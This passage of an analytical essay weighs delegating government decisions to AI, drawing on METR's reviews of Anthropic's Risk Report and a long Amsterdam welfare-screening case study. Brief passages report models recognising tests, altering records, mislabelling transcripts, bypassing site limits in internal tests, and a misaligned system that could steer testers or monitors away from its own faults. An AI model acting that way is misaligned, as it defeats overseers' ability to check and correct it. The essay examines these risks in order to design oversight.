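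Developers face this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also gives likelihoods in words, calling undetected severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". In the example, a reader who takes that to mean 0.2 per cent should delegate, but one who takes it to mean 2 per cent should not.

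In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

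That reasoning concerns how much damage an unsound system could do, and it gives little assurance that a given system is sound. An agency that relies on that reasoning should reconsider with each more capable model, because the possible loss will grow even if the chance of misalignment stays the same.

The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had more access for its later work on AI systems that do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted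 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do the job of a bank supervisor because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. These are good reasons to want a stronger inspector, but they don't show that the public would be better off with only Anthropic's account. A government inspector with legal powers could also become too close to the company.

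### The same test for officials

The calculation has so far assumed that officials are honest. Let *h* be the chance that a company or criminal group gains control of the officials' decisions during the year, and suppose this would also cost 20,000 units. If the AI system would remove that danger, it is the better choice when

*p* < (100 + 20,000*h*) / 20,100

If *h* is 1 per cent, the agency can accept up to about a 1.5 per cent chance of misalignment. But corrupt officials may do less damage than a misaligned system, because honest colleagues handle other cases and may report the corruption. If the corruption would cause a loss of only 2,000 units, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent.

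Replacing officials may not remove the danger of capture either. People still choose the system and approve its updates, and a company that once had to influence hundreds of officials may now need to influence only a few managers. If automation changes neither the chance of capture nor the damage it does, capture cancels out of the comparison and the limit returns to about 0.5 per cent.

An agency can estimate *h* from audits, convictions and the incentives it gives its own staff. Convictions alone will give too low an estimate, since some corrupt officials are never caught. Estimates for officials and machines are both uncertain, but people have studied bribery for much longer and know more about where to look for it.

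*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, compares what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want. The author calls the choice between them "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future systems. This is one person's judgement about one model. An agency also doesn't choose between a model and a median human acting alone, because its officials work under supervisors, auditors and courts.

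### Letting AI help to govern AI

The case for delegation may be strongest where people can't do the work themselves. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. At five minutes per transcript, the same review would have taken more than 400 people a year. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have checked far fewer transcripts.

Claude may overlook a fault in other copies of itself if it has the same fault. Its review found the four known incidents, which is some evidence that the review works, but they were all of a kind that Anthropic already knew about. People could independently check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared, and Anthropic could ask a different company's model to check others.

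Caputo proposes three further uses. An AI system could research when a company should run a full safety evaluation and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would accept or reject. It could decide where to send the limited number of testers who look for dangerous behaviour, as long as it explained its choices and a person approved any large change. It could also help allocate computing power. If access to AI becomes essential to ordinary life, users may need rights against companies that restrict it, much as people have rights when the state distributes essential benefits.

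Choosing where to test is a good candidate for delegation, because the system may notice patterns that people miss and a poor choice usually wastes only some of the testers' time. But a misaligned system could steer testers away from its own faults. The company could limit this risk by having people choose a fifth of the tests at random. If those tests found serious problems much more often than the system's choices did, the company would have reason to take the task back.

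Caputo thinks AI might eventually allow better government than human agencies can provide, because people may learn to understand an AI system's reasons better than an official's. He describes his analysis as preliminary and accepts that administrative law won't fit every problem. Administrative law also depends on someone outside the agency who can enforce its rules. If AI systems come to write the rules, check compliance and advise the people who could intervene, published reasons and comment periods will offer much less protection.

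### Why the power to withdraw matters

In the threshold example, an unsound system causes a loss of 20,000 units over a full year. If the damage builds up steadily and the agency can withdraw the system as soon as it notices, the loss is smaller and the agency can accept a higher chance of misalignment.

| Time before the agency withdraws the system | Loss if it is unsound | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
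| A year | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 81 days, as with the Philadelphia tip | 4,440 | 2.2% |
| 30 days | 1,640 | 5.7% |

The agency would need officials who could take over. If keeping their skills current cost 30 units a year, the break-even chance for withdrawal within 30 days would fall from 5.7 to 4.0 per cent, which is still eight times the original figure. But withdrawal helps only with harm that stops when the system does. If the system publishes every claimant's medical records on its first day, withdrawing it a month later won't make them private again. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The agency could delegate ordinary claims first and let only people delete or release records.

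*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October disclosures. This withdrawal was relatively easy because the company controlled the access and could continue its other work. A government that had dismissed its officials would find withdrawal much harder, and gradual disempowerment could leave it with nobody able to take over.

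A misaligned system might also influence whether the agency keeps it. In some of Anthropic's case studies, models altered records or mislabelled a transcript. The agency could make each grant of authority expire after a year unless someone renewed it, and base the renewal decision on evidence the system didn't produce, such as the independent doctors' assessments and complaints that claimants send directly to an auditor.

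Easy withdrawal would also let a minister remove a system that decides fairly but grants more claims than the government wants. Judges have secure jobs partly to prevent this kind of pressure. A legislature could let the agency suspend a system at once, but require it to publish its reasons and have an independent body review them within a month. The auditor should have stronger protection than the AI system, so that the agency can't dismiss the auditor for reporting that the system should be withdrawn.

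## A full comparison tested on welfare screening

In a 1995 review of *Imperfect Alternatives*, David Luigs complained that Komesar criticised other people's analyses but avoided giving a verdict himself. This is the most serious objection to the method. In the cement plant case, for example, Komesar explained what the answer depended on but didn't give one. An agency with thousands of claims waiting has to make a decision, and learning that every comparison so far is incomplete does little to help it.

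Another objection is that the factors have no common unit. An agency can count wrong refusals and months of delay, but nobody knows how many wrong refusals would be as bad as a loss of public influence over the agency. A break-even figure can settle a choice between two kinds of harm, but with five factors, someone who already favours the officials or the machine can probably find weights that give the answer they want. The agency needs no weights if one option is at least as good as the others on every factor, but that may be rare.

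Whoever makes the comparison is also flawed and may gain from the result. A minister may expect more blame for a machine's mistakes than for an official's, and a vendor wants a sale. Appointing somebody to check the comparison helps only if that person is less biased, which also has to be assessed. Publishing the data doesn't fully solve this problem, but it lets people with opposing interests look for each other's mistakes.

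Amsterdam offers an unusually good test of these objections. In 2023 the city tried out Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and then dropped it. The city had also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, and it gave journalists the model and its code.

### Six steps

A full comparison could go as follows.

1. State the goal, and how much harm each kind of mistake does to it.
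2. List the options that are really available, including an improved version of the present process.
3. Find out how well each option decides the same cases.
4. Ask who produced the evidence and who will choose, and what they stand to gain.
5. Compare the options on participation, scale, failure correlation and legitimacy too, and write "unknown" wherever nobody has measured.
6. If one option is at least as good as the others throughout, choose it. Otherwise make a provisional ranking and find the assumption that would reverse it.

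### The goal and the options

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for anything irregular and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may request the applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and this may delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces an MIT Technology Review article.

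Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first look at welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and reduce bias. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

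Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A city with that goal would compare quite different options, and the method can't show which goal Amsterdam should have had. For the goal it had, the main options were its caseworkers, the model alone, the model with staff checking its flags, and a reformed process without the model.

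### How the city built the model and corrected its bias

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The labels also depended on staff judgement, so the model could learn the staff's mistakes.

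The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

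To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between error and characteristics that tend to go with a non-Western nationality. The retrained model wrongly flagged both groups about equally often and was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the retrained model put them at a greater disadvantage.

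Even the question of whom the first model treated worse has no single answer, as figures from Lighthouse Reports show.

| Measure of wrong flags | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

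On the middle measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the top measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. But the figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and only 40 per cent of the others needed no investigation. If the city had brought the top measure to 15 per cent for both groups, the model would still have flagged about 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. The gaps can't all close while the groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation. That difference may partly reflect prejudice in the old labels, so closing the gap on any of these measures could leave real unfairness in place.

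The lack of a common unit is therefore a problem within individual factors as well as between them. The city's choice was reasonable, but someone who cared most about blameless applicants would have corrected the model differently.

### What the pilot found

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, the model labelled every application. An enforcement employee then checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second employee investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff could also send an unflagged application to the investigators. The city was therefore piloting the model and its staff together.

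The accounts disagree about whether caseworkers judged the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article says a person would review each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both may be partly right. Staff did look at applications, but according to the register, they did so after the model had labelled them, so their judgments weren't independent.

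The accounts also disagree about the result. Both Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center article say the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. But openresearch.amsterdam, which presents the city's account, says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Without caseworkers independently judging the same applications, either conclusion must rely on how caseworkers had done with other applicants. The accounts could conflict because they used different baselines.

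On bias, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city called its own bias analysis inconclusive, which is plausible given how few applications there were. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22 per cent gap would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if the model had wrongly flagged more than about 310 people, nearly a fifth of all applicants. At their normal rate, caseworkers would have flagged only about 110 people in total, rightly or wrongly. The model's earlier bias against men had reversed, although the city had not tried to correct it. Reweighting by nationality may have caused the reversal, but so could small numbers or a different mix of applicants.

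Lighthouse Reports has a simpler explanation for the larger number of flags. It thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A cut-off that is too low isn't surprising for a model trained on cases that mostly deserved investigation.

These figures leave out any faulty applications that both the model and the staff failed to flag, because those counted as sound even though no investigator had looked at them. Welfare recipients' representatives argued that only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. Caseworkers would find roughly that share if they flagged 7 per cent of applications and were right a little under half the time, so the 3 per cent may include only the problems they caught.

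### Why the city stopped, and who had a stake

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Groot Wassink later said a pilot showing an enormously biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city's elected council accepted his decision the following April.

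Groot Wassink had good reason to expect criticism. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. A biased model could have badly damaged him politically, while biased caseworkers were a familiar problem that drew less attention. His decision may have been right, but it is weak evidence that the caseworkers were better than the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls it "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own analysis had found to be biased. By June 2025 the city had postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

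The people on the other side also had interests. The developers were defending years of their own work, and Deloitte, a consulting firm that approved the project, had a €35,000 contract. Lighthouse Reports had spent four years investigating welfare fraud algorithms and finding discrimination, so its reporters may have expected to find more. Because of privacy law, the city had to run the reporters' tests on the applicants' data. The reporters saw no sign that the city had altered the results, but the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

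Even so, it helped that people with different interests could examine the model. The journalists discovered its bias against parents, which the city later admitted it had never checked for. This is a fair but limited answer to the objection about flawed choosers. Outsiders couldn't examine the caseworkers in the same way, because their reasons for suspicion aren't written in code.

### The process without the model

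The fourth option is hard to assess because the city had only begun to plan it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the elected council from mid-2024, admits that the city can't prevent bias, since everyone has some. It says that a second person already checks every decision on an application. The city planned simpler rules, a sharper distinction between honest mistakes and deliberate abuse, and a pilot of random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion.

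Random checks are useful for measuring bias and missed errors because they don't depend on anyone's suspicions, but they would be a poor way to catch fraud. If 3 per cent of applications are faulty, 97 in every 100 random checks will bother someone whose application is sound, compared with a little over half of the caseworkers' investigations.

The city's other measures are less informative. People rated its handling of welfare applications at 8 out of 10 in 2023, but most refused applicants gave it a failing mark. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people, and since 2020 it had registered only four with the word "discrimination" in the description. That count is a poor measure of how much discrimination there was, because the city doesn't sort these complaints by type and an applicant can't tell whether a caseworker would have flagged someone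 else.

The city could also have put the money it spent on the model into a reform. It estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus the Deloitte contract. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected council member, recalls a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more people to contact residents personally. At €75,000 a year each, the money would have paid for about seven of them for a year. If the savings forecast had been right, however, the model would have paid for itself in under three months. The forecast assumed that the model would choose better than caseworkers, an assumption that is disputed in the accounts.

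### The completed table

| | Caseworkers | Model alone | Model with staff checks | Reformed process without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and loss | More than half of investigations find nothing; missed errors unknown | Accounts of its wrong flags conflict; missed errors unknown | Unknown how many wrong flags staff removed | Unknown |
| Participation | Applicants can't see what makes a caseworker suspicious | The data it uses are public, and critics got some removed | Same, and staff can listen to an explanation | Unknown; the recipients' advisory body no longer exists |
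| Scale | Staff time limits the number of flags | One cut-off applies to every application | Staff time limits the number of investigations | Random checks add work; the total is unknown |
| Failure correlation | More wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals; overlap between caseworkers unknown | One fault affects every application | Unknown; staff see the model's label first | Unknown, but random checks could help measure it |
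| Legitimacy | Familiar, but critics call it discriminatory | Recipients' representatives opposed it | They opposed this too, though people make the final decision | Unknown |

In the participation row, the model does better than its critics might expect. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. The city went ahead, but it removed age and some other characteristics from the model because of the council's advice. Members could object to age because they could see it on a list, but they had no such list for caseworkers, whose process one member, Anke van der Vliet, also considered discriminatory. The council ceased to exist in 2024, so a reformed process would need another way for recipients to influence it.

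Elected politicians had less influence. By the time IJmker and her colleagues learned of the pilot, years of work had gone into it and the city planned to launch it that month. The city also hadn't decided which kinds of profiling it considered justified, which she thought was a political question that a bias test couldn't answer.

A mistaken flag was less harmful than a mistaken Robodebt calculation because it led to an investigation rather than a demand for money, though an investigation can still delay a payment.

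### What would reverse the ranking

No option is best in every row, so any ranking is provisional. The model alone comes last. If the journalists are right that its selections were no better than caseworkers', more than half of its flags were probably wrong, so even a reviewer only slightly better than chance would remove more wrong flags than right ones.

Choosing between caseworkers and the model with staff checks is harder. Suppose 45 per cent of investigations find a real problem, whoever chose the applications, and the model only leads to more investigations. Each extra 100 investigations then finds 45 faulty applications and troubles 55 people needlessly. The extra investigations are worthwhile only if finding a faulty application does more than 1.22 times (55/45) as much good as a needless investigation does harm. The city, which hoped to save people from debt, might think so, while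 the Participation Council presumably would not. But anyone who accepts the extra investigations could also ask caseworkers to flag more people, so this judgement is more about how many people to investigate than about who should choose them.

Based on the journalists' account, the city had no good reason to replace its caseworkers. Its best choice was probably to keep them and add random checks and simpler rules. No one has shown that these reforms work, and they rank first mainly because they would produce the missing evidence.

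Changing one assumption would put the model with staff checks ahead of the caseworkers. The new assumption would be that the model would choose better than they do if the city set the cut-off so that both flagged the same number of people. Suppose the 20 per cent improvement in internal tests meant that 54 per cent of its flags were right instead of 45. For every 100 investigations, the city would find nine more faulty applications and wrongly investigate nine fewer people. On that row the model would be better however one weighed the two kinds of mistake. Bias would not clearly favour the caseworkers, since they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city could add random checks and simpler rules to the model too, so those reforms would no longer be a reason to do without it.

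The assumption is plausible. Screeners who flag more people usually find a smaller share of real problems, because the extra cases are less suspicious. If the model flagged more people than caseworkers and was right about as often, it might well have been right more often with a stricter cut-off. But the internal tests had also suggested that the city had solved the bias problem, so they are not a reliable guide to how the model would have performed.

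A better success rate would not persuade someone who thinks the city should not use data about other people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect. De Zwart objected partly on these grounds. He also argued that the city had not shown the model to be necessary or useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and better evidence could answer that objection.

### How much the method settled

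Luigs's complaint is partly right about this case, because the method's ranking depends on a number nobody measured. But the method does rule out some conclusions that people drew from the pilot. The results don't show that caseworkers are fairer than the model, and the model's failure to meet the city's standard of certainty was no reason to prefer a process that hadn't met it either. Because of how the pilot was designed, the model's supporters in the city also couldn't say that it had outperformed the caseworkers.

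The comparison also shows that the city should have had caseworkers and the model judge every application independently, and had investigators check everything that either flagged. If the pilot lasted four months, as the register describes, the city was handling about 400 applications a month, or 4,800 a year. Suppose caseworkers and the model each flagged 7 per cent, or 336 people, and half of those flags coincided, leaving each with 168 that the other didn't share. If investigators found real problems in 50 of the caseworkers' separate flags and 80 of the model's, giving overall success rates of 45 and 54 per cent, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. De Koning's 12 months could therefore have been enough. Splitting the applications at random between caseworkers and the model would have taken nearly three years to detect the same difference reliably.

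This design would have required investigating about 504 people in a year instead of 336, a real burden on applicants. The city could have reduced that burden by attaching no consequences to the extra checks, as it did in its first test. The Participation Council might still have called them disproportionate.

Amsterdam's record contains too little evidence to settle the choice, although the city did much more than most. Lighthouse Reports says that Rotterdam never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and that France's social security agency never audited its model for bias. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also from Lighthouse Reports, notes that few systems built on responsible-AI principles have faced independent scrutiny from reporters. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, likewise finds little evidence about how public-sector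 AI behaves in use. Most governments would have to write "unknown" in more cells than Amsterdam did, and whoever decides how to treat missing evidence will largely determine the outcome.

In practice that often means keeping people in charge. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting possible welfare fraud, was unlawful on human rights grounds. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). Halting profiling leaves caseworkers to decide whom to suspect, unless the government switches to random checks, and governments rarely measure how biased caseworkers are.
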